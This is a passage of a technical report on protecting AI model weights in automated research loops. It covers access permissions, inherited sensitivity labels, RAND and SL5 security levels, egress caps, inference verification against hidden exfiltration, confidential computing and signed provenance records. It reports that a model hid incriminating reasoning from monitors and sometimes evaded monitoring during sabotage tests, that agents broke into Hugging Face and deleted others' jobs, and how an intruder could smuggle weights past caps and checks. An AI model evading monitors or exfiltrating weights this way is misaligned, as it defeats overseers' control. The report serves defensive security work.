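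Models may also learn to hide their intentions from monitors that read their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's most capable released model, is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. The key service's log avoids this problem because it records what a principal requested, regardless of what the model wrote.

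Access logs are also easier to check than transcripts, because normal use is regular. In the invented loop, each evaluation server should load each candidate once, so a second request is worth checking. RAND recommends decoys, which here could be a fake checkpoint that no job needs to load. Any request for it is suspicious, so the system can raise an alert without judging the requester's intentions.

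### Running a model without holding its weights

A developer can let far more people run a checkpoint than load it, because the server that runs it can filter and record requests, limit their number, and reject them once a person's permission ends. These controls don't work on someone who has already copied the weights.

For systems that must withstand insiders, RAND recommends that even authorized users use copy-resistant interfaces, built with as little code as possible. These interfaces make it easier to reduce the number of people with direct access, because those who lose it can still work with the model.

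Running a model still needs its own permission. The contractors who accessed Mythos Preview without its biological filters never had its weights. A researcher who may query ordinary candidates should therefore need separate clearance for a reduced-refusal model. Anthropic has a comparable rule for Claude Gov, its national security models, which refuse fewer requests in that field. Every user needs at least a Secret clearance and must work on an accredited network. As of February 2026, Anthropic did not monitor what these users did, so it relied on vetting them to prevent misuse.

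Some research, such as mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal calculations), needs the weights and the values the model computes from them, not just the model's answers. A researcher can submit code that runs where the weights are stored and returns only the results. Somebody has to check the code and how much data it returns, or the researcher could use the code to copy the model piece by piece.

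### Permissions in the invented loop

The table illustrates one way to divide the five operations in the invented loop. It does not describe any real developer's rules.

| Principal | Load | Run | Export | Promote | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Only through a job with approved code | Up to the label they have clearance for | No | May approve, with a second person | May request |
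| Training job | Parents named in its specification | Only as part of training | No | No | Its own temporary files |
| Loop agent | Only through a job, within its own experiment | Candidates from its own experiment | No | May nominate | May request |
| Evaluator | The candidate under test | For the tests | No | No, it only writes scores | Its own cached copy |
| Security officer | No | No | May approve, with a second person | May block | May approve, with a second person |

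The security officer cannot load or run anything, because someone who approves exceptions should not be able to use them. If hidden code in a checkpoint file takes over the evaluator, it can falsify scores and damage cached copies, but it cannot promote or export a checkpoint.

The four agents in Athanor built on one another's checkpoints, and limiting each agent to its own work would prevent this. The developer can instead define all the agents on one project as a single experiment, so that they can share checkpoints with matching labels. An agent would then need a person's approval to use a checkpoint from another project or one with a higher label.

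### Labels for checkpoints that nobody has tested

Every candidate needs a label from the moment a job saves it, but at that point nobody has tested it. The safest starting point is the label of its parents. Suppose the invented developer uses labels from 1, for small experimental models, to 4, for its most capable models with reduced refusals. The label of a new checkpoint is then at least

L(child) ≥ max(L(parent 1), …, L(parent k))

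A merge of a label-2 model and a label-4 model gets label 4. A quantized copy keeps the label of the original, an adapter takes the label of its base model, and a distilled model takes at least the label of the model it imitates.

The formula gives only a minimum label because training can make a checkpoint more dangerous than its parents. If a job trains a label-3 model on data that may weaken its refusals, the result should get label 4 until tests show otherwise. Lowering a label is riskier than raising it, so lowering should require more thorough tests than the loop's own and a decision by someone outside the loop.

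Developers already apply common policies to whole classes of models. In its February 2026 inventory, Anthropic presumed that fine-tuned versions were about as capable as their base models and had not evaluated their alignment separately. The risk was low because the strongest base model was Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and few people used the fine-tuned versions. OpenAI is stricter with Astra models, which must pass alignment tests before staff can use them as coding agents, and then go through a period of restricted use before wider internal release.

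Inherited labels tend to rise over time. The checkpoint that the Athanor agents submitted had 22 others in its ancestry. If 5% of checkpoints carried label 4 and the ancestors were independent of one another, the chance that at least one of 22 had that label would be

1 − 0.95²² ≈ 68%

Most merged checkpoints would soon have the highest label, so the labels would no longer help anyone decide who should get access. The developer can avoid this by keeping reduced-refusal models out of ordinary merges and testing the checkpoints it plans to reuse so that it can lower their labels.

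A label in a file name or folder name is lost when somebody renames or moves the file, so the key service should store the label with the decryption key. A renamed copy needs the same key, so requesting it still returns the original label. This does not cover a new checkpoint that a job makes from decrypted weights, so the job has to report accurately which checkpoints it used when it requests a key for the new one.

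### RAND's five security levels

How strict these controls must be depends on who might attack. For each of its five categories of attacker, RAND listed the minimum measures needed at the matching security level. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Examples of measures for access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Access rules and a log for sensitive files |
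| SL2 | Most professional opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system, monitoring of all copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Central storage with few users, interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Isolated storage, confidential computing, hardware protection for logs |
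| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, no alternative way to recover keys |

RAND advises developers to centralize all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems from SL2 onward, because many other controls depend on it. Rules about loading checkpoints have no effect on copies the developer has forgotten. In the invented loop, the evaluation servers could fetch each candidate from central storage when needed and erase it afterwards, which would remove half of the 800 lasting copies a day. This would increase network traffic and make repeated tests slower to start.

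SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 does, mainly by reducing the number of people with authorized access and hardening the interfaces they use. The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to something like the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The dispute did not cover automated loops, where a developer could limit access to 20 people and still have thousands of jobs and agents that can load weights.

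The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Their views on the top two levels ranged from the belief that SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker to the belief that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

Centralizing weights does not protect the knowledge behind them. RAND points out in a later report that this knowledge can leak even through conversations or visible screens.

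### The SL5 draft standard of March 2026

The most detailed public plan for the highest security level, SL5, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025. It wants AI developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is version 0.1 and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. It adapts an existing catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but may not endorse all of it.

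The draft's main use case is a developer approaching fully automated AI research. Its central design is an isolated network that contains a weight enclave. The network may connect several of the developer's sites over encrypted links but has no connection to the outside. The weight enclave is isolated further and contains the only systems with direct access to the weights of "covered models", those above a capability threshold that the developer sets. Training, fine-tuning, interpretability work and the servers that run the models are all inside the enclave. An enclave must fit in one building complex, and its outgoing connection is deliberately slow, so large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted physical media.

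Only software that has been tested, approved and cryptographically signed can run in the enclave, and the AI chips themselves reject unsigned code. Nobody may write and run code interactively there. The draft also addresses attacks that combine approved operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that leaks data. Developers could prevent this by having the chips' firmware accept only approved sequences, or by joining many small operations into larger ones that are checked as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such methods are feasible for training and other expected work.

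AI-written experiments run outside the enclave, with few privileges, in confined environments on the wider network. They do not need full human review. In one arrangement the draft suggests, a covered model inside the enclave sends a high-level research plan to less capable models outside, which carry it out.

This suits experiments on small models better than it suits the invented loop, which trains the large model itself. If that model is covered, it has to be trained inside. If each of the 200 daily candidates needed a change to the training code and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take 100 hours a day, or the full working day of 12 or 13 people.

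The developer can avoid most of these reviews by signing one training program and letting agents change only the datasets and settings it reads. Claude Sonnet 5's experiment on an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 shows that an agent can make progress by changing the data. But poisoned data can alter a model without any change to the code, and according to the draft, even the best available detection methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

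For people, the draft assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to the access it involves.

| Level | Obligations and checks |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Standard confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring, periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also gives notice of travel and accepts dual authorization; interviews with the person and references |
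| SenL-5 | Also follows special rules for custodians of weights and accepts restrictions after leaving; intensive monitoring |

Dual authorization means an action runs only after two authorized people approve it. For operations on weights, at least one of them must have SenL-5. Only people at that level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. The developer repeats background checks every 18 months for SenL-1 and every 13 months for SenL-5.

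Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to protect against a state. Companies cannot use the records used for a government clearance, and privacy law in California and Illinois may limit monitoring. The levels also have no obvious equivalent for AI agents, which have no employment history or references. The draft treats misaligned models as a kind of insider threat but leaves specific measures to later versions. Until then, a developer can base an agent's permissions on how thoroughly it has tested the underlying model and how much of the agent's work it monitors.

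### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Neither company claims to meet SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current industry best practice falls short of SL5 and will probably still fall short when AI research becomes automated. The following details come from the developers' own reports.

In February 2026, Anthropic listed ten notable controls on its weights. They include the login and network rules already described, and a requirement that a second employee approve requests for access to weights. Staff devices run only approved software, and cloud settings block attempts to write weights to storage outside the protected area. Anthropic also separates networks by sensitivity, limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, and collects its logs centrally, where software searches them for unusual patterns.

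The program excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it covers. Anthropic defines them as anyone who has persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights, which includes ordinary engineers who work on those systems. The ten controls may hinder such insiders, but Anthropic does not claim that they are enough. If the company counted agents as insiders, the definition would also cover an agent that can start training jobs.

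Anthropic aims to keep comprehensive central records of all its critical AI development activities by January 1, 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, AI will search these records for security threats and for concerning behavior by human and AI insiders. Such records could provide the kind of monitoring data Anthropic lacked in the cluster incident, when it couldn't show why an agent deleted other people's jobs. They would also describe in detail how Anthropic builds its models, so the company has to restrict access to the records as carefully as to the checkpoints.

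After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. On August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, which was then in development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised stronger protection and encryption for the weights and paused all internal Astra work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

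Eleven days later, OpenAI described isolated environments for any job that runs model-written code, and network controls intended to keep a single compromised job from reaching the internet. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. The company had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest planned training run on August 28 but kept holding back some smaller experimental runs. When it released the model on September 3, OpenAI confirmed that it had encrypted Astra checkpoints and tightened access controls on them.

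In its August and September posts, OpenAI does not state how many people can load an Astra checkpoint or who controls the encryption keys. Encryption protects against someone who steals a disk regardless, but how well it protects against insiders depends on those two facts.

### Whether isolation slows research too much

Many researchers need to inspect models, change code and rerun failed jobs quickly, and an isolated network slows all of this. A developer that accepts the delay may fall behind competitors that do not. The experts in RAND's study argued most about measures that would do a lot of harm to productivity, collaboration and culture.

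On May 5, 2026, Anthropic wrote that initial discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. It postponed its study of them to September to work on more general security improvements, which it expected to improve safety more in the meantime.

On October 19 the company reported that it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security practices. It had spent most of the effort running workloads in these environments to find out how much they would reduce productivity. It did not publish the result, and it had not focused on physical security to the same degree. It plans to deploy inference systems, the servers that run finished models, in isolated environments in the near future, and it has begun to implement some of the other controls. The SL5 team is also testing designs. According to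 a profile of Thiergart by MATS, an AI safety training program, her team is prototyping mock data centers in coordination with frontier developers.

Anthropic's plan to isolate inference first makes sense because inference is the easiest work to isolate. Its software changes less often than research code, and its users need only the answers. But automated loops create their checkpoints during training, and success with inference would not show that a developer can isolate training at an acceptable cost.

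OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Fortune (2026) reported that the pause after the Hugging Face incident had delayed Astra's release by some weeks. Isolation caused only part of that delay, because OpenAI was also expanding its monitoring and strengthening its alignment tests. It also had to move running projects to new environments at short notice. A developer that designs a loop for isolation from the start would avoid much of that disruption, but its debugging and code review would still be slower.

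How much isolation slows research also depends on how much of the work needs a powerful model's weights. The agents in Athanor worked on a model with 4 billion parameters, and small models like that can stay outside the enclave. If agents can find good training methods on small models and send only the best ones inside for a final run, isolation will slow a minority of experiments. If the methods stop working at larger scale, the agents will have to experiment on the large model, and the objection to isolation becomes much stronger. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures showing which case applies to its own research.

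## Limits on copying weights out

Even an isolated network has to release some data, such as test scores, answers to prompts and reports on experiments. An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. It works because a model's weights are far larger than almost everything else the system produces. A report on an experiment takes up kilobytes or megabytes, while one candidate in the invented loop takes up 200 GB. A cap that leaves plenty of room for reports can make stealing the weights take weeks, even if the thief has passed every login check and nobody has noticed.

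### How long a theft takes

The time needed to move a model through a capped connection is

t = 8Pb / r

where P is the number of parameters, b the number of bytes per parameter and r the cap in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits. At a cap of 1 Mbit/s, the weights of the invented model need 8 × 100 billion × 2 / 1 million = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
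|---|---|---|
| Full training state | 1.4 TB | 130 days |
| Weights at 16 bits each | 200 GB | 18.5 days |
| Weights at 4 bits each | 50 GB | 4.6 days |
| Adapter with 100 million parameters at 2 bytes each | 200 MB | 27 minutes |
| Decryption key | 32 bytes | Under a millisecond |

The same cap allows 10.8 GB out per day. Sending out 10 MB of test results for each of the loop's 200 daily candidates would use less than a fifth of that. The candidates themselves total 40 TB a day, and sending out one day's worth would take about ten years, so the evaluation servers have to be on the same side of the cap as the training jobs.

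The cap gives the developer time to react. OpenAI's monitoring schedule allows an hour to raise an alert and pause the activity. In that hour, 450 MB could leave through the capped connection, which is only about 0.2% of the invented model's weights but enough for two complete adapters.

The limit has to apply to the total data leaving through all exits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes a different 1/10,000 of the weights from each. If each server had its own allowance of 1 Mbit/s, the thief could copy out the whole example model in 160 seconds.

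### Small differences between related checkpoints

The formula assumes that the thief starts with nothing. In an automated loop, most checkpoints differ from their parent by a few hours of training, and a thief who already has the parent needs only the difference. Let D be the size in bytes of the smallest file from which the thief can rebuild the new checkpoint. The time is then

t = 8D / r

and D can be far smaller than Pb. An adapter shows why. Suppose one layer's weights form a table of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers. A common type of adapter describes the change to that table as the product of two thin tables, one of 10,000 by 8 and the other of 8 by 10,000. It stores 160,000 numbers instead of 100 million.

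Ordinary training can change every weight, and the changes may not fit into such a compact form, but they may still compress well. If one bit per weight were enough to record them, D would be 12.5 GB for the invented model, and the theft would take 28 hours instead of 18.5 days. The actual size of D depends on how much the loop trained between the two versions. A developer can estimate it by compressing the difference between each promoted checkpoint and the most closely related version outside the protected system. This estimate may be too high, because a thief might have a better compression method.

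The thief may be able to copy the training data instead of the difference in weights. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, the agent made progress by choosing training data. A dataset of 10,000 examples at 2 kilobytes each would pass through the cap in under three minutes, and someone with the base model could then repeat the training.

Some models are built on a public base. The agents in Athanor began with a model that anyone can download, and the leaked Mistral model was a retrained version of Llama 2. For such models, an egress limit protects only what the developer has added. If the base is secret, the limit also protects the base until the first theft succeeds. The thief may lag behind at first, because the invented loop promotes 37 newer checkpoints in the 18.5 days it takes to copy one out. After that, the thief can keep up by copying only the differences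 between versions, until the developer trains a new base.

### The limits in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft standard requires a physical limit on the outgoing connection of each weight enclave, the isolated area that holds the most sensitive weights. The limit has to be in hardware because an intruder who took over the network software could switch off a software limit. Thiergart and colleagues intend it to hold even if every other control fails. Developers set the limit according to the model's size and the attackers they expect. The draft suggests no number and lists the right thresholds among its open questions.

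The draft also states that the limit assumes protected models are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they are not, the developer needs other controls. The invented loop easily meets this condition, with 200 GB of weights and 2 GB of daily results, but a thief who has the parent checkpoint could take a small difference in minutes or hours. The condition compares the model's size with that of its legitimate outputs, but protection in a loop depends on how the cap compares with D. A developer that sets the cap by model size alone will overestimate the protection of every checkpoint with a public or stolen relative.

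A low cap forces the developer to reduce legitimate traffic. Thiergart and colleagues suggest placing systems that use a lot of data inside the enclave, combining results before they leave, and removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. The developer should also track bandwidth use and check the traffic for hidden messages. The US government control that the draft builds on requires regular exfiltration tests, in which staff try to get data out.

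These limits hinder training across several sites the most. Each enclave must fit in a single facility and must not connect directly to another enclave, so large transfers between sites have to travel on encrypted physical media. Machines that train one model together normally exchange gradients at every step. For the invented model, one set of gradients at 2 bytes per parameter is 200 GB. If a step took ten seconds, the machines would exchange gradients 8,640 times a day over a fast network, while a courier might manage one exchange a day.

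Thiergart and colleagues concede that distributed training may be infeasible under this rule. They offer one speculative alternative, in which separate sites do reinforcement learning and synchronize once a day by courier. They also ask whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state, even with several encryption devices in series. If no one can, a developer that wants SL5 protection will have to train each protected model at one site or find a method that rarely needs to synchronize.

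### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025 as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as preliminary and, unlike most of the other measures, experimental. The company activated the protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing whether the model needed them.

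The first benefit of limiting outgoing traffic was that Anthropic understood its own systems better, because it had to find out what data was leaving and why. This also helped it detect intrusions. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal weights before being detected, so in May 2025 they were not yet that low. It also described the limits as preparation for networks with no outside connection, in case those became necessary. Its plans for the following period included reducing the exceptions to its controls, which matters for the limits because one unlimited connection defeats a cap on all the others.

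By February 2026, Anthropic was describing the limits as a way to make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Copying out a 2 TB model at 1 Mbit/s would take 185 days, or 46 days if the thief first reduced its weights from 16 bits to 4. Anthropic does not publish the actual rate, which would help an attacker plan, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft from its systems would take.

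### Checking answers for hidden weights

A server that answers the public cannot have a cap of 1 Mbit/s. Rinberg and colleagues use the example of a 1 TB model whose servers send out 1,000 GB a day, or about 93 Mbit/s. An intruder who controlled those servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers and, in principle, copy out the whole model in a day. The defender therefore has to check the answers. This is one use of inference verification, which tests whether an output came from a given model running correctly.

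A language model generates text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, choosing each partly at random. A starting value called the seed determines the random numbers, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can work out which tokens the server should have chosen. Rinberg and colleagues propose a design in which a gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed. An isolated verification server then recalculates the expected tokens for a random sample of the logged answers and reports significant differences to the security team. The verification server processes each finished answer in a single pass, which uses the hardware several times more efficiently than generating it.

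Honest servers' outputs don't match the replay perfectly. GPUs round their results and may add the same numbers in a different order, so two almost equally likely tokens sometimes swap ranks. In the experiments, this could happen at about 2% of tokens. The verifier therefore accepts any token that rounding could plausibly explain. If it would accept n tokens at some position, an intruder can hide at most log₂ n bits there, which is zero when n is 1.

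Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on 500 prompts with open models of up to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculate that less than 0.5% of the traffic could carry hidden information. The check would therefore cut the maximum leak rate from 93 Mbit/s to under 0.5 Mbit/s, and stealing the 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one. With the same traffic, stealing the hypothetical 200 GB model would take at least 40 days, but a 200 MB adapter could still be copied out in about an hour.

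These figures hold only if the logs and the verification server are trustworthy and the intruder cannot predict which answers the server will check. They also exclude other ways to leak the weights, such as signals in the timing of the answers. The paper's abstract gives a false alarm rate below 1%, but its list of contributions gives 0.01%. If these are rates per token, one in twenty answers of 500 tokens would trigger a false alarm at 0.01%, and nearly all of them would at 1%.

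Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, address this problem by combining evidence from many answers. In their tests of four open models, between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, so a single mismatch means little. Their monitor gives more weight to mismatches where the expected token was well ahead of the alternatives, because rounding rarely explains those. It keeps a running score M, which starts at 1, and updates it after each answer:

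M ← M × (1 + λ(A − q))

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of the chosen kind and 0 otherwise. The developer measures beforehand how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and q is a cautious upper estimate of that rate. λ determines how strongly one answer counts, and the monitor sets it using only earlier answers. If q is 5% and λ has its highest permitted value of 10, an answer with a mismatch multiplies M by 10.5 and one without halves it. The full monitor averages seven such scores, each for a different minimum lead of the expected token.

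For an honest server, M does not grow on average, so a theorem of probability limits the chance that it ever reaches the alarm level of 200 to 1 in 200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add 0.5% for the possibility that q is too low, which brings the total false-alarm risk to at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This limit holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving software stay as they were during calibration. An automated loop changes its model many times a day, so it would need a new calibration for each candidate it serves this way.

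The team drew 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each model. When the intruder did not know the seed, the monitor flagged every leaking stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and flagged no honest streams. When the intruder knew the seed, the monitor caught every leaking stream at the two higher of three leak rates on one model, and only at the highest rate on another. It caught few or none on the other two models. For comparison, the team tested a rule that raised an alarm at the first token the 2025 classification rated dangerous. At least 98% of honest streams triggered that alarm. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine evidence over time, so this result counts against the alarm rule but not against their limit on hidden information.

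Some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token went unnoticed for the full 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking the invented model's weights would take more than 50 trillion tokens, but leaking a 32-byte decryption key would take fewer than 9,000. The developer should therefore keep keys where the software that writes the answers cannot read them.

Inference verification can also show whether a server is running the right checkpoint. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a replay could reveal that a server had secretly switched to a 4-bit version of a model. Within 300 tokens, output from the 4-bit version scored as more suspicious than output from the original model in over 99.9% of comparisons. A variant that also compares the model's internal values needed two tokens. Two checkpoints from the same training loop may differ less than a model and its 4-bit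 version, which would make them harder to tell apart.

Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, is an author of all three papers. On October 19, 2026, the company reported its own prototype, which runs on production traffic and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic. A signature lets the receiving system detect any change made after signing, which is useful in a loop where one model's answers become another's training data.

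The signatures have exposed one extremely rare fault, which Anthropic describes as benign. The check therefore works on real traffic and can find errors that other tests missed. One accidental fault is weak evidence of how well it would detect an intruder. The company has not published error rates or costs for the prototype.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data in use by decrypting it only inside a protected part of the hardware. In the version the SL5 draft asks for, the AI chip does not rely on the computer around it:

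1. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and signs a record of what it loaded.
2. The key service checks this record and releases the checkpoint's key to that chip.
3. The chip blocks the surrounding computer from part of its memory and only then decrypts the weights there.
4. It runs only signed code and encrypts everything it sends to neighboring chips.
5. It encrypts the results before it lets the computer read that memory again.

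If the weights are decrypted only inside the chip, an intruder who controls the surrounding computer finds only encrypted files. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short of this because they still rely partly on the CPU. The weights are also exposed to physical attacks, since they are unencrypted inside the chip while it calculates. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want tamper protection for the computing cores and their memory. For example, the chip might erase its data if someone opens it.

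According to the draft, current products also have no defense against leaks built from sequences of approved operations. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, has the chip's firmware check the order of operations and does not depend on the CPU. Another option is to join operations into larger, verified ones, which requires no help from the chip's manufacturer but makes the software harder to write.

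Manufacturers need years to add such features, and nobody can retrofit them to finished chips. Thiergart and colleagues therefore advise developers to negotiate with manufacturers while a chip is still being designed, and to test a sample on delivery. They also leave open whether suitable chips will arrive in time. Confidential computing does not replace the egress limit, because even a perfect chip has to release its results.

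### An approved export

Some copies have to leave, for example when a cloud company hosts a finished model or an outside laboratory tests a candidate. At 1 Mbit/s the hypothetical model would take 18.5 days to send, so staff will be tempted to raise the cap for an afternoon. But anyone inside, including an intruder, could then send data out faster too. It is safer to leave the cap in place and send the copy on an encrypted drive.

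The SL5 draft requires encrypted media for large transfers and two approvers for operations on weights, but it does not include a request form. A developer could use one with five fields, filled in here for an invented export to a testing laboratory.

| Field | What it settles | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Which machine at which site may hold the copy | One server in the laboratory's secure room |
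| Recipient | Which person and organization are responsible for it | The laboratory's head of security |
| Purpose | What the recipient may do with it | Run one set of safety tests, with no further training |
| Expiry | When the permission ends | 14 days after arrival |
| Proof of receipt | How the developer learns that the right file arrived | A signed statement within two days |

The request also includes the checkpoint's digest, a short cryptographic fingerprint, so nobody can substitute another file after approval. The approval step could follow Anthropic's rules for internal access to weights, which require a physical key, a second person's approval and a justification. Permission under those rules expires automatically.

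Before approving a copy, the developer should check the recipient's security. LLaMA and a Mistral model both leaked from copies that recipients had obtained legitimately. Anthropic requires outside companies that host its models to have controls equivalent to its own, including audit logs, protection against insiders and approval rules for deploying models.

The developer then encrypts the copy with a new key made only for this export and sends the drive without the key. When the drive arrives, the recipient's machine calculates the digest of the encrypted file and signs a statement containing the digest, the time and the machine's identity. If the statement matches the developer's record, the key service releases the key to that machine. If the drive goes missing, the developer never releases the key, so whoever finds the drive can't read the 200 GB of data on it. The developer then sends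 another copy encrypted with a new key.

On the expiry date, the key service stops releasing the key, and the recipient signs a statement that it has destroyed the copy. If the recipient's hardware keeps the key and the decrypted weights in protected memory, the copy becomes unreadable the next time the machine restarts. On ordinary hardware, the recipient could have saved the decrypted weights on the first day, so the developer would have to rely on the signed statement alone.

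## Signed records linking checkpoints to code and data

A testing laboratory can use a digest to confirm that it received the right checkpoint, but not to learn how the developer made it. To document that, the developer needs a signed provenance record, which links the digest to the code, data, settings and parent checkpoint used to make the file.

SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software supply chains, recommends explicit evidence about each file, even when access to storage is restricted. In theory, if only official training jobs can write to checkpoint storage, every file there must come from an official job, and signed records are unnecessary. SLSA advises against this inference because such access rules are almost impossible to get right and keep right.

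### One record, step by step

Suppose a job in the invented loop has just finished the day's 137th candidate. It saves the 200 GB of weights as ten files, or shards, of 20 GB each, about the size that Hugging Face recommends according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). The training platform, meaning the scheduler and storage services that run the job, calculates a digest of each shard:

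dᵢ = H(shard i)

H is usually the SHA-256 function, whose output is 32 bytes long whatever the size of the file. Nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. The platform lists the file names and digests in a manifest and combines the digests into one root digest:

R = H(d₁, d₂, …, d₁₀)

R identifies the whole checkpoint, so other records can refer to it by a single value. Signing the manifest is also safer than signing each shard separately. With separate signatures, an attacker could replace shard 4 of candidate 137 with shard 4 of candidate 136, and every signature would still be valid.

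Next, the platform adds the inputs to the record. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) recommends recording the datasets and how the job sampled them, the training scripts and settings, the software environment, the hardware, the running time and a digest of the job's log files. A commit identifies the exact version of the scripts, and a container image, which packages all the libraries a job uses, identifies the software environment. The record needs both because a different library version can change the result of the same script.

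The complete record for a fine-tuning job might look like this. All entries are invented, and the table shortens the digests.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Day 84, candidate 137 |
| Root digest | 4be1…09c7 |
| Shard digests | 01: 77a0…, 02: e41c…, 03: 0b9d…, 04: 5512…, 05: fa38…, 06: 216e…, 07: 8cc4…, 08: 3d07…, 09: b6f1…, 10: c95d… |
| Parent | Day 83, candidate 52, root digest 9d02…e6aa, used as starting weights |
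| Optimizer values | New, not taken from the parent |
| Training code | Commit 5f3c9e1 |
| Container image | a810…77d4 |
| Datasets | Math problems, version 14 (digest 60fe…), 70% of examples; code repairs, version 6 (digest 1ac9…), 30% |
| Models that wrote or graded the data | Day 80, candidate 11, root digest e7b3…, wrote the math solutions |
| Settings | Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, learning rate 0.00001, 512 examples per step, 1,200 steps |
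| Random seed | 20417 |
| Hardware | 256 GPUs of one type, driver version 12 |
| Started by | Agent 3, working for researcher 18 |
| Job | Number 4127, 09:12 to 10:48, digest of log files 92d5… |
| Sensitivity label | 3, inherited from the parent |
| Signature | Training platform, certificate valid from 10:48 to 10:58 |
| Log entry | Number 16,737, entered at 10:49 |

The last two rows belong to the wrapper around the signed statement, because the platform creates them while signing and logging it. Tan and colleagues would store only a hash of the random seed. That keeps the seed confidential, but anyone rerunning the job has to get the seed elsewhere.

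A researcher working alone can keep a record with many of these fields. *AcroMELD* (Abramov, 2026) describes training a 39-million-parameter model to find form fields in PDF documents. Each checkpoint carries digests of the data index, the code, the configuration and the pretrained parent, along with the optimizer values and the random-number state. Abramov notes that this prevents a checkpoint from silently drifting from its registered data and code, but doesn't make the experiment correct.

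### The in-toto format and the kinds of claims

Programs can check thousands of records only if the records share a format. The most common format is the four-part statement defined by in-toto, an open framework for securing the steps of a software supply chain.

| Part | Content | For candidate 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The version of the statement format | Version 1 |
| Subject | The names and digests of the files concerned | The ten shards |
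| Predicate type | The kind of claim that follows | Training provenance |
| Predicate | The claim itself | Parent, code, datasets, settings and the rest |

An envelope holds the statement and its signature in one file. The in-toto format leaves the required contents of a predicate for others to define, so a statement with an almost empty predicate still follows the format.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes three kinds of signed claims:

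- integrity claims, that a model had a certain digest
- provenance claims, that a certain process made the model from certain inputs
- property claims, that the model has some other property, such as a test score

In the invented loop, the platform would sign the integrity and provenance claims, and the evaluator would sign the scores. A recipient decides whether to trust the signer, then checks the signature, before relying on a claim's content. A valid signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has changed it since, but the claim may be false.

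CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as soon as possible after creating it, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and a later signature. It also advises checking the signature immediately before loading the model. If an evaluation server checked a candidate checkpoint's signature only on arrival and loaded the checkpoint a week later, it would not detect a change made in between.

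### What the model-signing library covers

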